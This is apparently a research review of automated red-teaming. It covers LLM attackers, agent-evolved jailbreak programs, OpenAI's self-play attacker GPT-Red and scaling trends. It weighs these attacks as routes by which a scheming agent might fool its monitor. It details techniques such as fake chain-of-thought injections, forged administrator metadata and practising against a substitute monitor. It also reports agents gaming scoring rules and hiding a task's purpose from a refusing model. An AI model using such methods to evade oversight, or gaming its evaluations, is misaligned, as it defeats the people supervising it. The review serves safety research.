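No attacker found a useful attack against GPT-4o in its first cycle. Kritz and colleagues conclude that sampling attacks from a model that has no failures to learn from is the wrong approach. Most of PAIR's successes came on the first or second query, but its attackers had worked examples and faced older models. Hagendorff and colleagues' attackers had a tested list of strategies, and each of their successes on GPT-4o took only one conversation. The three studies used different requests and judges,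 so the comparison is loose. Still, it suggests that knowing in advance what works can replace much of the feedback, and that current models produce less of this knowledge on their own than people can give them.

Kritz and colleagues also found that when attackers judged their own success in early runs, they counted many failures as successes. The team had to add a separate judge, and then a second one that the attackers never saw, to keep them from exploiting the first.

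### Do safety-trained models refuse to attack?

These experiments work only if the attacker model complies. Kritz and colleagues report that most capable models at first refuse to jailbreak another model. An experienced red teamer on the team overcame this in a conversation with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Without disguising the task, the red teamer persuaded the model that such testing helps safety more than it does harm.

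The team then took the same conversation, which one person had developed on one model, and placed it unedited at the start of other models' contexts. It removed the refusals of 10 of the 12 models listed, including reasoning models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

The two exceptions failed for different reasons. An older version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept refusing, and even when it agreed, it often went back to refusing a turn or two later. DeepSeek-R1's reasoning showed that it mistook the harmful request for one addressed to itself, and it declined. Yet in Hagendorff and colleagues' study, which used different instructions, R1 succeeded on more requests than any other attacker. One failed attempt to enlist a model is poor evidence that it can't or won't attack.

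Some models that had agreed to help refused partway through, which Kritz and colleagues call "regret". o3 usually did this only after the target had answered. In Hagendorff and colleagues' experiment, DeepSeek-R1 also often withdrew on ethical grounds once it recognised that the jailbreak had worked, while Grok 3 Mini kept asking for more detail.

Refusals can also distort measurements. In *MultiTurnPSB* (2026), a study of medical chatbots, Claude Sonnet played the attacker under instructions that described it as a red-teaming researcher. It refused more often as the conversation went on. The software did not detect the refusals and sent them to the target as if they were attacks, which made the scores for the third and fourth turns unreliable. At the second turn, the last with reliable scores, Claude's attacks on another copy of Claude produced unsafe replies 49.4% of the time, compared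 with 28.3% for attacks by GPT-4o-mini.

Kritz and colleagues tested more widely how well models attack copies of themselves, using 50 requests and no human strategies. Over 12 months, success rates rose by 28% for Claude models and by 66% for both Gemini and OpenAI models. The rise may mean that newer models attack better, defend worse or both. The rise matters for monitoring because a developer may well use the same model as agent and monitor.

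This evidence bears only indirectly on scheming agents. Refusal training teaches a model to turn down people who ask for attacks, but a scheming agent would be pursuing its own goal without being asked. None of these experiments shows whether the reluctance would carry over to that case, though they do show that a model that refuses to produce attacks can still have considerable ability to do so.

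### Agents that rewrite the attack method

In all the work so far, people designed the procedure and the attacker model supplied the wording. *AUTORISE* (Gautam, Bahramali and Atluri, 2026) lets an agent redesign the procedure. The three Microsoft researchers gave Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, a program that generates jailbreak prompts and told the agent to improve it. The agent changes only the program and leaves the models' weights as they were, whereas *GPT-Red* (2026) trains the attacker itself with reinforcement learning.

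In each cycle the agent reads the latest results, writes down a hypothesis about why they turned out as they did, and edits the program. The new version then runs for five minutes against the targets, and three judge models from different companies vote on every reply. The agent keeps the edit if the overall score has risen and undoes it otherwise. The score is

$$S = 0.60\,r + 0.10\,(d + n + c + t)$$

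where r is the share of attempts that succeed, d measures how varied the prompts are, n how new they are compared with the last three cycles, c how many categories of harm they cover and t how many of the targets they get through to. The agent also sees the judges' explanations, sample replies and success rates for each technique. This is far more feedback than a monitor would normally give.

To find out whether freedom to rewrite the program matters, Gautam and colleagues ran three versions of the search against GPT-4.1, each for 30 cycles from the same starting program:

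| What the agent could change | Mean success in cycles 18 to 30 | Success in the best cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical settings only | 46% | 55% |
| Settings and written descriptions of techniques | 64% | 83% |
| The whole program | 79% | 85% |

Each increase in freedom raised the late average, and Gautam and colleagues attribute the gain to the larger range of possible edits. The best cycles suggest that the extra freedom mainly helped the agent sustain a high score. An agent that could only add written techniques reached 83%, almost as high as the unrestricted one, but couldn't maintain that score because its new prompts soon resembled its old ones. The score rewards variety and novelty, and an agent that can write code can easily produce many variations. That ability would be of little use to an agent that needed to get one action past a monitor. The experiment also covers only one target,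 with one run for each version.

Success on other models was lower. Gautam and colleagues took 200 successful prompts from a longer search against four targets and sent them unchanged to five models that the search had not attacked, though one of the five, GPT-5.2, had served as a judge in the search. On average, 40.0% of the prompts worked, compared with 23.0% for the strongest of eight existing prompt collections. Much of this lead came from GPT-4.1-mini, a close relative of one of the four targets, on which 88% of the prompts worked. Without that model, the averages were 28.0% and 19.5%. On GPT-5.2, the best-defended of the five, only 3% worked.

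A second search, against GPT-5.4 and o4-mini, produced prompts that worked more evenly. They succeeded in 40.5% to 44.5% of attempts against three models from other companies, but in only 8.5% against GPT-5.2. Because the models' replies vary at random, prompts that had worked on the two models used in the search often failed when the researchers sent them again. Those that had worked on GPT-5.4 succeeded again about 29% of the time, and those for o4-mini about 43%. An agent with only one attempt could therefore fail with an attack that had already worked on the same model.

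The two searches took about 15 hours in total and cost $116 in model usage fees. The first found 579 jailbreaks at about 7 cents each, and the second, against the harder targets, found 258 at about 29 cents each. Over half the money went to judging.

The agent began with nine known techniques and standing instructions that suggested many more. In the first search, three of the nine accounted for 90% of the successes. In the second, the original techniques worked only 1% to 2% of the time, and the agent turned to two others, which produced 97% of its jailbreaks. One writes the request in a cipher that the target learns from examples, and the other puts a long series of harmless questions and answers before the request. Gautam and colleagues call these structural inventions, but Kritz and colleagues cite papers from 2024 on both. When its original methods stopped working, the agent picked suitable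 replacements and got them running without help.

Refusal was a minor obstacle. The instructions describe the job as security research, and under these instructions Claude Opus 4.6 edited attack code for 150 cycles in the second search. The separate model that wrote the individual prompts was more of a concern. The instructions warn that this model may refuse or produce weak prompts, and advise the agent not to reveal what the prompts are for.

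The weak results on the best-defended models already look dated. In *RedDarwin*, Ma, Wu and colleagues (2026) turned 47 published jailbreak methods into programs that an agent could edit and combine. The agent improved 44 of them, and their average success rate rose from 18.8% to 47.3%. One method that replaces words with symbols went from 0.5% to 60.5%, so an attack that no longer works may still contain a usable idea.

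Those averages are inflated because they come from the same requests and models that guided the revisions. For a stricter test, Ma and colleagues froze the programs and ran the best of them on new requests against three new models. The revised and newly created attacks succeeded 64.6% of the time, compared with 37.5% for the original ones. Some of these programs still query a target repeatedly, so these rates don't measure success at the first attempt. Individual attacks carried over unpredictably. One fell from 96.5% during development to 12% on Gemini 3.8 Flash, while another rose from 78% to 84%. An agent that practised on substitutes for its monitor could end up with several strong attacks but no way to tell which would work on the monitor itself.

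Feedback from the real target largely solves that problem. When Ma and colleagues let coding agents choose freely among the attacks, with ten queries to the target per request, the agents succeeded on all 50 test requests against GPT-5.6 Sol, 92% against Claude Sonnet 5 and 80% against Gemini 3.8 Flash. Franco's runs of TAP on other Anthropic models from 2026 never exceeded a success rate of 8.8%. Part of this gap must come from the stronger attacks, but the studies also differed in their requests, targets and judging. Franco required four of five judges to agree that an attack had succeeded, whereas Ma and colleagues relied on one judge model, which they checked against human judgments on a sample of replies.

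The gradient-based algorithms that agents wrote in *Claudini* also worked well on new models. The best ones were developed on three small models, with random text as the target output. They made Meta-SecAlign-70B, which was specially trained to resist prompt injection, obey an injected instruction in all 50 test cases, while the strongest earlier method succeeded in 82% of cases. But these algorithms need the weights of each model they attack, so an agent could not run them on a monitor whose weights it can't access.

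The agents in *Claudini* depended heavily on earlier human work. Claude Opus 4.6 reduced the loss that GCG minimises to 0.12 when it had a library of 33 published methods, but only to 2.12 when it had GCG alone and internet access. Most of the progress came from combining known methods and tuning their settings, and the researchers saw no fundamentally new algorithm. They suspect this is partly because their set-up made the agent run a complete attack to test even a small idea.

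Late in one run, when it could find no more real improvements, the agent began to exploit the scoring. It made the attack string longer than the rules allowed, tried many random starting points and reused its previous best string. Its score on the practice request improved sharply, but these tricks did not work on the requests it had not seen. An agent practising against an imitation of its monitor could make the same mistake, and would find out only when the real monitor flagged the action.

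## How much stronger is a model trained to attack?

A developer can train the attacker itself instead of having an agent rewrite an attack program, as in *AUTORISE*. The usual method is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training strengthens the behavior that earned a reward.

OpenAI has trained models to attack for several years. In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024) trained attackers to write both jailbreaks and prompt injections. Earlier automated methods had struggled with injections because attackers can use them to cause anything the user doesn't want, even a reply in the wrong language, and no single grader covers every goal. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a similar effort to find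 weaknesses in the company's browser agent.

GPT-Red, which OpenAI announced in July 2026, is far larger. Its training used roughly as much computing power as the reinforcement learning stage of the company's recent GPT-5 models. OpenAI uses it only internally, to find prompt injections and train other models to resist them.

### Training by self-play

In self-play, an attacker and its opponents learn at the same time by competing. GPT-Red began as a copy of GPT-5.5, OpenAI's best model at the time. Its opponents, called defenders, were a varied group of OpenAI models. As *GPT-Red* describes it, a round of training has seven steps:

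1. The program picks a task, such as making slides from a folder of reports, and a defender to carry it out.
2. It picks a place where hostile text could plausibly appear, such as one of the reports, and gives GPT-Red a goal, such as getting the defender to delete a directory.
3. GPT-Red drafts attacks, tries them on the defender and submits one. The program discards the earlier tries.
4. Automatic checks examine the submitted attack. If it is invalid, GPT-Red gets no reward.
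5. The program inserts the attack, and the defender continues its task.
6. GPT-Red earns a reward if the attack achieves its goal. The defender earns one for ignoring the attack and completing the original task.
7. Reinforcement learning updates both models.

Without the checks, an attacker could win by changing things that no real attacker controls, such as the user's instructions to the agent. GPT-Red may alter only one tool response or a small set of unprotected files, and sometimes its text must fit a given format or length. The checks did not stop all cheating. In one exercise where the defender's instructions banned Unicode symbols, an attacker model asked in Chinese for an answer in Chinese, and the grader counted the answer as a violation. The researchers report that their attackers often exploit such ambiguities.

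The variety of defenders also matters. Attackers trained against a single defender often settled on one narrow type of attack. When the researchers trained only the attacker, it became good mainly at beating the defender it had trained against. An attacker that faces defenders with different strengths is rewarded for finding each one's weaknesses.

In a smaller controlled run, the attacker's success rate dipped whenever the defender learned to resist its current approach, then recovered as the attacker found another. Early attacks simply told the defender to ignore previous instructions. Later attacks were more elaborate and included "fake chain-of-thought" attacks, in which the inserted text imitates the defender's private reasoning and the defender treats it as its own.

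### What GPT-Red can see

The researchers call GPT-Red's access black-box because it never has the defender's weights. But it gets much more information than a chatbot user would. Before attacking, it usually receives the user's latest message and the original text that its attack will replace. After a query, it sometimes receives everything the defender did from that point on, and often the log-likelihoods of the defender's tokens, which measure the probability the defender assigned to each one. Judge models can give it further feedback.

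GPT-Red therefore often has log-likelihoods as well as text. The paper includes no run without the log-likelihoods, so it is unknown how much of GPT-Red's success depends on them.

GPT-Red also has a computer terminal, where it can write code to produce and test many variants of an attack. In one exercise it worked out a secret four-digit PIN by repeatedly narrowing the range of possible values. In another it sent five versions of an attack five times each to find one that worked reliably. Gautam and colleagues found that prompts that had worked once were unreliable, and this repeated testing deals with that problem. An attacker that gets only one query can't use either technique.

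### Separating the effect of queries from the effect of training

PAIR's results left open whether an attacker learns much from its failures or mostly benefits from having many tries. OpenAI's researchers tested this using an internal model without refusal training. They kept its weights fixed and had it try to make a GPT-5-series model break its higher-priority instructions. They compared independent attempts with the same number made in sequence, where the attacker could read the result of each attempt before writing the next.

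Success rose with the number of queries in both conditions, but it was higher when the attacker could learn from earlier results, especially with many queries. So a capable model benefits from feedback more than PAIR's quickly diminishing returns suggest. The result may not hold for an attacker that gets only a flag, because this attacker had much richer feedback.

*GPT-Red* compares its model with people on scenarios from a 2025 public competition in indirect prompt injection, where the attack is placed in material that an agent reads while it works. Models wrote new attacks to replace those of the human contestants, with GPT-5.1 as the target. GPT-5.5 did about as well as the contestants when it couldn't query the target. It did much better when it could test drafts on the target, and GPT-Red did better still. OpenAI's announcement of *GPT-Red* says that GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios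 and the humans in 13%.

Much of that gap comes from the queries, since GPT-5.5 also did much better than the humans once it had them. Comparing GPT-Red with GPT-5.5 at an equal number of queries better isolates the effect of training. GPT-Red still had the higher success rate, and it also tended to use more queries when it could choose the number. The researchers caution that people may find kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not try.

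GPT-5.1 was also a fairly easy target by the time of the test. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.1 scored 0.423, where 1 is perfect resistance, on a set of known injections delivered through search results and function calls. GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model of the next generation, scored 0.910.

Training made the most difference on hard tasks. In another test, GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 each attacked a programming agent that ran on GPT-5.4 mini. Each attacker had ten tasks that involved making the agent leak data, and it could choose their order and carry lessons from one to the next. Both made similar progress on the easy tasks, but GPT-5.5 then stalled while GPT-Red kept finding new successful attacks. With only ten tasks and three runs per attacker, the result is suggestive at best, but it fits the training's purpose of keeping the attacker improving as its opponents became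 harder to beat.

### Attacks that fit one target

Attacks that GPT-Red adapts to one model may not work on another. In an early training run, the researchers trained an attacker against nine defenders with fixed weights, then tried the attacks it found against each one on the other eight. The attacks did not always transfer well. The researchers welcomed this as a sign that the attacker was adapting to each defender instead of relying on one universal trick. It would be a drawback for an agent that can practise only on a substitute for its monitor.

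Replayed attacks work better when the new target is an older model from the same family. The researchers replayed attacks from GPT-Red's training against other GPT models, up to GPT-5.2, and the attacks succeeded up to nearly twice as often on the earlier GPT-5 models. This matters for developers who use an older, cheaper model as a monitor.

A test on a working system shows how much an attacker can gain by practicing on an accurate simulation of its target. The target was Vendy, an AI agent built by Andon Labs that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. Vendy chats with customers, sets prices and orders stock. GPT-Red received a description of Vendy and a closely matching simulation, where it could send attacks and watch which tools the simulated agent used. GPT-Red had three goals: to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, to have Vendy order a new item worth over $100 and offer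 it for $0.50, and to cancel another customer's order.

After practising in the simulation, GPT-Red achieved all three against the real Vendy. The attack used false metadata suggesting the message came from a trusted administrator. The researchers describe this as a test with incomplete knowledge of the target's underlying model and software, but GPT-Red still had a good copy to practise on. An agent would have to build or find such a copy of its monitor. Vendy is also a single system, and its job was to respond to customers' messages rather than to be suspicious of them as a monitor should be.

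### Adversarial training as a defence

In adversarial training, a developer attacks a model during its training and rewards it for resisting. Researchers first developed the technique for image classifiers. For language models, the difficulty has been finding enough varied attacks. A model trained on a fixed collection may learn to recognise those attacks but remain vulnerable to others.

A trained attacker can supply new attacks as the defender improves. A controlled experiment compared defenders trained against three kinds of attacker. Two had fixed weights, and of these, one wrote attacks without querying the defender while the other could query it to refine them. The third learned through self-play. The defenders that faced the self-play attacker improved fastest and ended up the most robust.

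OpenAI then trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of GPT-Red's attacks and kept the stronger half for testing. It also kept whole data sets out of training, along with every task in which the agent writes code. Weaker predecessors of GPT-Red had supplied attacks for training earlier models, starting with GPT-5.2 according to the paper and GPT-5.3 according to the announcement.

| Test of GPT-5.6 | Result |
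|---|---|
| GPT-Red writes new attacks in the competition's scenarios | Under 4% of attempts succeed |
| Attacks by the competition's human contestants | None succeed |
| Fake chain-of-thought attacks | 95.9% fail, compared with 5.2% on GPT-5.1 |
| GPT-Red's strongest saved attacks, and attacks in unseen data sets and tasks | Between just over 50% and 89% fail, depending on the test |

This is a large improvement. GPT-Red could query GPT-5.6 in the first test, so GPT-5.6 was resisting an attacker that adapted to it. The test also left out the extra safeguards that surround the model in real products. According to OpenAI, the training did not reduce GPT-5.6's general abilities or make it refuse more legitimate requests, either of which would have been an easy way to make it harder to attack. In the last row of the table, however, attacks that the researchers had selected for strength still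 often worked.

The figure of under 4% can't be compared directly with GPT-Red's 84% on GPT-5.1. In an August update to the system card, OpenAI defines the newer rate as successful attacks divided by all queries to the defender. The 84% is the share of scenarios in which GPT-Red found a successful attack. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives the exact rates per attempt as 3.77% for Sol, 3.32% for the mid-sized Terra and 2.94% for the small Luna. If every attempt had an independent 3.77% chance, at least one of 50 attempts would succeed about 85% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, and the successes may cluster in a few easy scenarios, so the share of scenarios with a success is probably lower. Attacks that came directly from the user, rather than through material the agent read, succeeded only 0.05% of the time against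 Sol.

A more basic limitation is that OpenAI built both the attacker and the defender. GPT-Red finished training before GPT-5.6 existed, and GPT-5.6 then learned from its attacks, so GPT-5.6 faced the attacker it was best prepared for. During self-play, the attacker's success also dipped each time the defender caught up, then recovered, so the low rate on GPT-5.6 could be another temporary dip. OpenAI plans to train stronger successors to GPT-Red, and their results against GPT-5.6 or its descendants would be more informative.

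The human-written attacks are some evidence against this worry, since GPT-Red did not help write them. But people wrote them to beat older models and did not revise them after they failed on GPT-5.6, so this was not an adaptive test.

The gains also seem limited to the kind of attack GPT-5.6 trained on. GPT-Red had less training in jailbreaks than in prompt injection, and OpenAI found GPT-5.6 Sol about as resistant to jailbreaks as GPT-5.5. Ma and colleagues' coding agents jailbroke Sol on every test request.

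Tests of OpenAI's other safeguards for GPT-5.6 show that blocking a known attack doesn't prevent new ones. OpenAI spent over 700,000 GPU-hours on an automated search for universal jailbreaks, which work on many requests without changes. The best one it found got past all the safeguards and completed 10% of a set of cybersecurity tasks. After OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, the same attack completed none. Yet testers from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found new universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity requests in every round of testing, often within hours, and expected to find more. They had help that most attackers would lack, including access to the monitoring model's reasoning and immediate feedback on its verdicts.

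### A small attacker with less feedback

An attacker from outside OpenAI would make a fairer test, but outsiders can find it hard to run one because the target's owner can stop their trial and error. In *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful*, Limbach, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) trained their own attacker and considered testing it on OpenAI's models. OpenAI suspended their account during preliminary experiments, although they had been granted research access for red-teaming. They left out Anthropic's models for similar reasons.

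Indirect Harmfulness Optimization (IHO) trains LLaDA-8B, a small open diffusion language model, as the attacker. A diffusion model starts with a row of blanks and fills them in using the text on both sides, whereas most language models write from left to right. The attacker fills 32 blanks to make a short prompt, with no planning and no list of persuasion strategies to follow.

In each training cycle, the attacker writes prompts for a set of harmful requests, the target answers them, and a judge model scores each answer from 0 to 1. The program pairs prompts that drew high scores with prompts that drew low ones. Training then lowers the loss

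$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(p^+)}{\pi_0(p^+)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(p^-)}{\pi_0(p^-)}\right]\right)$$

where p⁺ is the better prompt of a pair and p⁻ the worse one, π_θ is the probability that the attacker now gives a prompt, and π_0 is the probability that it gave before training. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly training holds the attacker to its starting point. The loss falls as the better prompt becomes more likely and the worse one less likely. This method does use gradients, but only through the attacker's own weights. From the target it needs nothing except text.

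Limbach, Dornbusch and colleagues trained an attacker for each target on 60 requests and tested it on 40 others. Every method in the table had up to 512 tries per request. Jailbreak-R1 is an earlier attacker trained with reinforcement learning. The "untrained" column shows a method that uses LLaDA-8B without further training.

| Target | PAIR | Jailbreak-R1 | Untrained | IHO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
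| Qwen2.5-7B | 85% | 88% | 68% | 97% |
| Qwen2.5-7B with a detector | 23% | 55% | 30% | 65% |
| Llama-3-8B | 40% | 68% | 50% | 80% |
| Llama-3-8B, latent adversarial training | 12% | 38% | 23% | 45% |
| Llama-3-8B, continuous adversarial training | 17% | 45% | 23% | 53% |
| Llama-3-8B, Circuit Breakers | 12% | 17% | 25% | 72% |
| Llama-3-8B, Circuit Breakers with a detector | 0% | 10% | 20% | 57% |

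The two adversarially trained versions of Llama were trained to resist small numerical changes to their internal processing, not attacks in words. This made them harder to jailbreak than the ordinary version, but IHO still succeeded on about half the requests. Circuit Breakers, a defence that disrupts a model's processing when it begins to produce harmful content, nearly stopped PAIR and Jailbreak-R1 but not IHO. The detector is a separate model that reads each prompt and reply and replaces harmful replies with a refusal, much as a monitor might. It lowered IHO's success rate on Qwen2.5-7B from 97% to 65%, but helped far more against PAIR.

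These rates come from the same judge that IHO was trained to satisfy, which could inflate them. One of the researchers therefore labelled a sample of the apparent successes without knowing which attack or defence had produced them. The automatic judge had overstated success rates by up to 213%, making the highest overestimate about three times the corrected figure. IHO still outperformed the other methods after correction, but its rate fell most against Circuit Breakers, which makes that result, its most striking, one of the least certain.

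The most realistic target was GLM-5.3-Flash, a commercial reasoning model behind a content filter whose workings the researchers didn't know. With 128 tries per request, Jailbreak-R1 succeeded on 22.5% of requests and the untrained method on 27.5%. IHO succeeded on 85.0% after training against GLM, and on 92.5% after training only against Qwen2.5-32B, an open model. These figures also predate the human correction.

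Surprisingly, practice on a different model worked at least as well as practice on the target. The researchers suspect that Qwen, which is easier to jailbreak, gave the attacker more early successes to learn from. If so, hiding a monitor's verdicts may offer less protection than it seems to, because an attacker could learn the general skill on another model. However, both attackers still had 128 tries per request at the real target.

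Transfer was also less reliable in the wider set of tests. It worked best between models of similar robustness. Attackers trained on weakly defended models did badly against strong ones, and attackers trained on strong models lost some of their success against weak ones. An agent that trained on a substitute monitor would therefore need some idea of how robust the real one was.

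## Does a more capable attacker beat a more capable target?

Limbach, Dornbusch and colleagues trained a small attacker model that jailbroke a much more capable commercial model on most requests. A scheming agent would probably lack such training and have to rely on its general ability. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov et al., 2025) measured how much general ability helps an attacker. The first version of the paper covered more than 500 attacker-target pairs, with models of many sizes from several families, and the revision, which appeared at the ICLR 2026 conference, covers more than 600.

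The team used four attack methods in which a language model replaces the human red teamer, as in PAIR and TAP. It first removed the refusals of all 22 attackers, because a model that refuses can look unskilled, as GPT-3.5 probably did in the original PAIR experiments. It counted an attack as successful if any of up to 25 attempts worked, a generous standard.

### Three trends

Attack success rose with the attacker's general ability, which the team measured with MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice exam in subjects from physics to law. The paper gives the correlation as 0.88 in one place and 0.84 in another. The difference matters little because, with 22 attackers, a correlation of 0.84 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.65 to 0.93. With either figure, general ability accounts for more than 70% of the variation in attack success.

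Attack success fell sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker. Panfilov and co-authors infer that attackers with fixed ability, such as people, may become ineffective against future models. They also expect open models to become a greater threat to systems already in use as those models improve. The same reasoning applies when a developer keeps the same monitor while the agents it monitors improve.

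The third trend is that an attacker's scores on MMLU-Pro's social-science questions predicted its success better than its scores in science, technology and mathematics. This fits how the attacks work, since most of them rely on persuading the target. The team takes the trend as a reason for developers to measure and limit how persuasive and manipulative their models are. But models that do well in one subject tend to do well in the others, and 22 attackers is a small sample for separating the effects. Questions on psychology or economics also test knowledge about people, which isn't the same as skill in influencing them.

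Some separate evidence suggests that persuasion improves with scale. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that, in experiments on political opinions, larger models changed people's attitudes more, and further training aimed at persuasion could increase the effect. Unlike a monitor, however, the people in those experiments were not trying to detect an attack.

### The capability gap

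The capability gap is the attacker's general ability minus the target's, based on their MMLU-Pro scores. It is positive when the attacker is the more capable of the two. For each target, Panfilov and co-authors fit a line that relates the gap to the attack success rate (ASR):

$$\text{logit}(\text{ASR}) = k\,\delta + b, \qquad \text{logit}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Here δ is the capability gap, k is the slope, and b sets the success rate when attacker and target are equally capable. The logit of a success rate is the logarithm of its odds. A rate of 80%, for instance, has odds of 4 to 1. Solving for the success rate gives

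$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(k\delta + b)}}$$

A line fitted to the logit of the success rate always gives rates between 0% and 100%, whereas a line fitted to the rate would eventually leave that range. Converted back to success rates, the logit line becomes an S-shaped curve, steep in the middle and flat at both ends, because each equal step in the gap multiplies the odds by the same factor. If that factor is four, one step raises a success rate of 50% to 80%, but a rate of 95% only to 98.7%, and a rate of 1% only to 3.9%.

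To illustrate the size of the effect with invented values, suppose that the slope is 2, the attacker scores 70% on the exam, and the target scores 50%. Converting both scores to logits and subtracting the target's from the attacker's gives a gap of 0.85.

| Attacker's score | Target's score | Capability gap | Success if b = 0 | Success if b = −2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 50% | 0.85 | 84% | 42% |
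| 70% | 70% | 0 | 50% | 12% |
| 50% | 70% | −0.85 | 16% | 2% |

Attack success drops steeply down the table as the attacker loses its advantage over the target. It drops by a similar amount from the fourth column to the fifth, although neither model's ability changes. A developer could produce the second drop by training the target to resist attacks.

Each curve describes one target, so the gap changes along the curve only because the attacker changes. A good fit therefore shows that stronger attackers do better against that target. Testing whether stronger targets resist better requires comparing the curves of different targets, and those targets also differ in how much safety training their developers gave them.

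### The early Llama models

The early Llama models don't fit the trend because they resist attacks much better than their general ability predicts. Likewise, the PAIR and TAP methods nearly always failed against Llama-2 but did far better against GPT-4, a much more capable model. They also did well against Vicuna, a Llama model that researchers had trained further on chatbot conversations. Llama-2 and Vicuna had broadly similar abilities, and the main difference was that Meta had trained Llama-2 heavily to refuse harmful requests.

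Treating the Llama models as outliers and keeping the trend for the rest is reasonable for a forecast about typical models, since most developers in the sample presumably did a more usual amount of safety work. It is less reasonable for monitors, because a monitor's developer can choose how much to train it against attacks. The Llama models are the most useful cases in the data for that developer.

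GCG, which uses gradients, could still jailbreak Llama-2 about half the time. A model with heavy refusal training can also resist attacks by refusing anything that looks suspicious, including legitimate requests. A monitor that flagged inputs this way would raise many false alarms.

### Evidence from human attackers

The UK AI Security Institute approached the question from the target's side. It compared how well models scored on GPQA, an exam of graduate-level science questions, with how well they withstood attacks written by people. Ability explained very little of the difference in robustness, with an R² of 0.097. (R² is the share of the variation that a fitted line accounts for.)

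*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes the public competition in March and April 2025 that produced the attacks. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to make 22 AI agents break their own rules, for example by showing one patient's medical records to another. Around 62,000 attempts worked, and every agent failed at least once on every kind of task. The organisers, from the company Gray Swan AI and the institute, then selected 4,700 of the best attacks and ran them on 19 models.

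More capable models were slightly more robust on average. But GPT-4.5, which the organisers describe as ten times the size of GPT-4o and clearly more capable, did not show a comparable gain in robustness. Extra reasoning helped Claude 3.7 Sonnet marginally and o3-mini hardly at all. The organisers also note that o3-mini and o4-mini had similar abilities but very different robustness. That comparison is weaker because o4-mini was not in the competition, so none of the selected attacks had been developed against it.

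*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a later competition, with 272,000 attempts against 13 newer models. An attack usually had to make the agent do something harmful and leave no sign of it in the agent's final message to the user. Success ranged from 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, despite that model's high capability. The correlation between capability and robustness was again weak. Most of the models ran with reasoning switched off, so capability scores measured with reasoning on would overstate their ability in the competition.

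Ability explains little of the large differences between models. The UK AI Security Institute attributes them mostly to the effort companies put into developing, testing and deploying safeguards. Its main evidence is how long its experts took to find a universal jailbreak. For requests about biological misuse, the time rose from 10 minutes to more than 7 hours between two models released six months apart. The experts broke the first model with a publicly known attack but had to invent a new one for the second.

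Two models released six months apart may also differ in ability, so that comparison is inconclusive. A comparison within one model is more convincing. Davies (2025), a member of the institute's team, reports in the talk *State of Jailbreaks* that one model took about 5 hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. The model's general ability was the same in both cases, but the developer had done different amounts of work to protect each subject.

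Attack times also varied among recent models from different companies, from about 30 minutes to about 5 hours. Davies calls time a rough measure, and it depends on who is attacking and what they already know. The times also cover whole systems, which can include separate classifiers that watch the conversation, so they don't measure the chat model's resistance alone. They do suggest that a well-made monitor can add hours to an attack, even by skilled people.

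### How far the findings conflict

Panfilov and co-authors' correlation of 0.84 or 0.88 relates an attacker's ability to its success, whereas the institute's R² of 0.097, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.31, relates a target's ability to its resistance. The institute's figure does not compare attackers, so it does not contradict the finding that stronger models attack better. Dziemian and colleagues report that a small number of skilled participants had a disproportionate influence on their results, which suggests that the attacker's skill matters among people too.

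The evidence conflicts on whether a more capable target is harder to attack. Panfilov and co-authors found a sharp effect, while the competitions showed a weak one. Some of the difference may be due to chance. If the institute's comparison covered all 19 models, its correlation of 0.31 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.17 to 0.67, which is consistent with either no relationship or a fairly strong one.

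The competitions tested mainly leading commercial models, which differ less in ability than models in a sample ranging from small open models to large ones. This narrower range makes any relationship with ability look weaker. Commercial developers' safeguards also vary widely, which can hide the effect of ability.

*Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack* (2025) tested 40 models from 12 families with an attack that repeatedly adjusts a string of text added to the request. It eventually jailbroke every model, but within a family, where the developer is the same, larger models generally took longer. In the Qwen2.5 family, the average number of rounds rose from about 2 for the smallest model to almost 56 for one with 32 billion parameters. There were exceptions, with some larger models taking fewer rounds than smaller ones. Size is only a stand-in for ability, and this attack has little to do with persuasion.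 Still, the result fits the idea that ability helps a target somewhat when safety training is similar, and that differences in training outweigh this effect across companies.

The studies also measured success differently. Panfilov and co-authors let each attacker make up to 25 attempts at a goal. The institute's comparison used the average success rate of a fixed set of attacks that were not adapted to the model under test. Dziemian and colleagues divided successes by attempts. If attempts were independent and equally likely to work, their success rates of 0.5% to 8.5% would mean a 12% to 89% chance of at least one success in 25 attempts. Real attempts don't meet either condition, but the calculation shows how much the counting method can change the apparent difference between models.

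The choice of ability test may also matter. GPQA tests only science, and science scores were the poorer predictor of an attacker's skill in Panfilov and co-authors' data. If a target also needs social understanding to notice manipulation, GPQA would be a poor predictor of its resistance too, though nobody seems to have tested this.

The capability gap alone also can't explain some earlier results. When Kritz and colleagues had models attack copies of themselves, the gap was always zero, yet newer models succeeded more often than older ones. TAP's attacker, Vicuna-13B, was far less capable than GPT-4 but usually succeeded against it. However, TAP used GPT-4 as its evaluator and did much worse with a weaker one. Success probably depends on the capability of the whole attacking system, including whatever gives the attacker feedback.

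The forecast that human attackers will become ineffective has not come true so far. The UK AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested by late 2025, and its testers still found them in GPT-5.6 in 2026. But human attackers can improve too. Davies says his team develops more sophisticated attacks each time defenders improve, and human red teamers can now use strong models as assistants.

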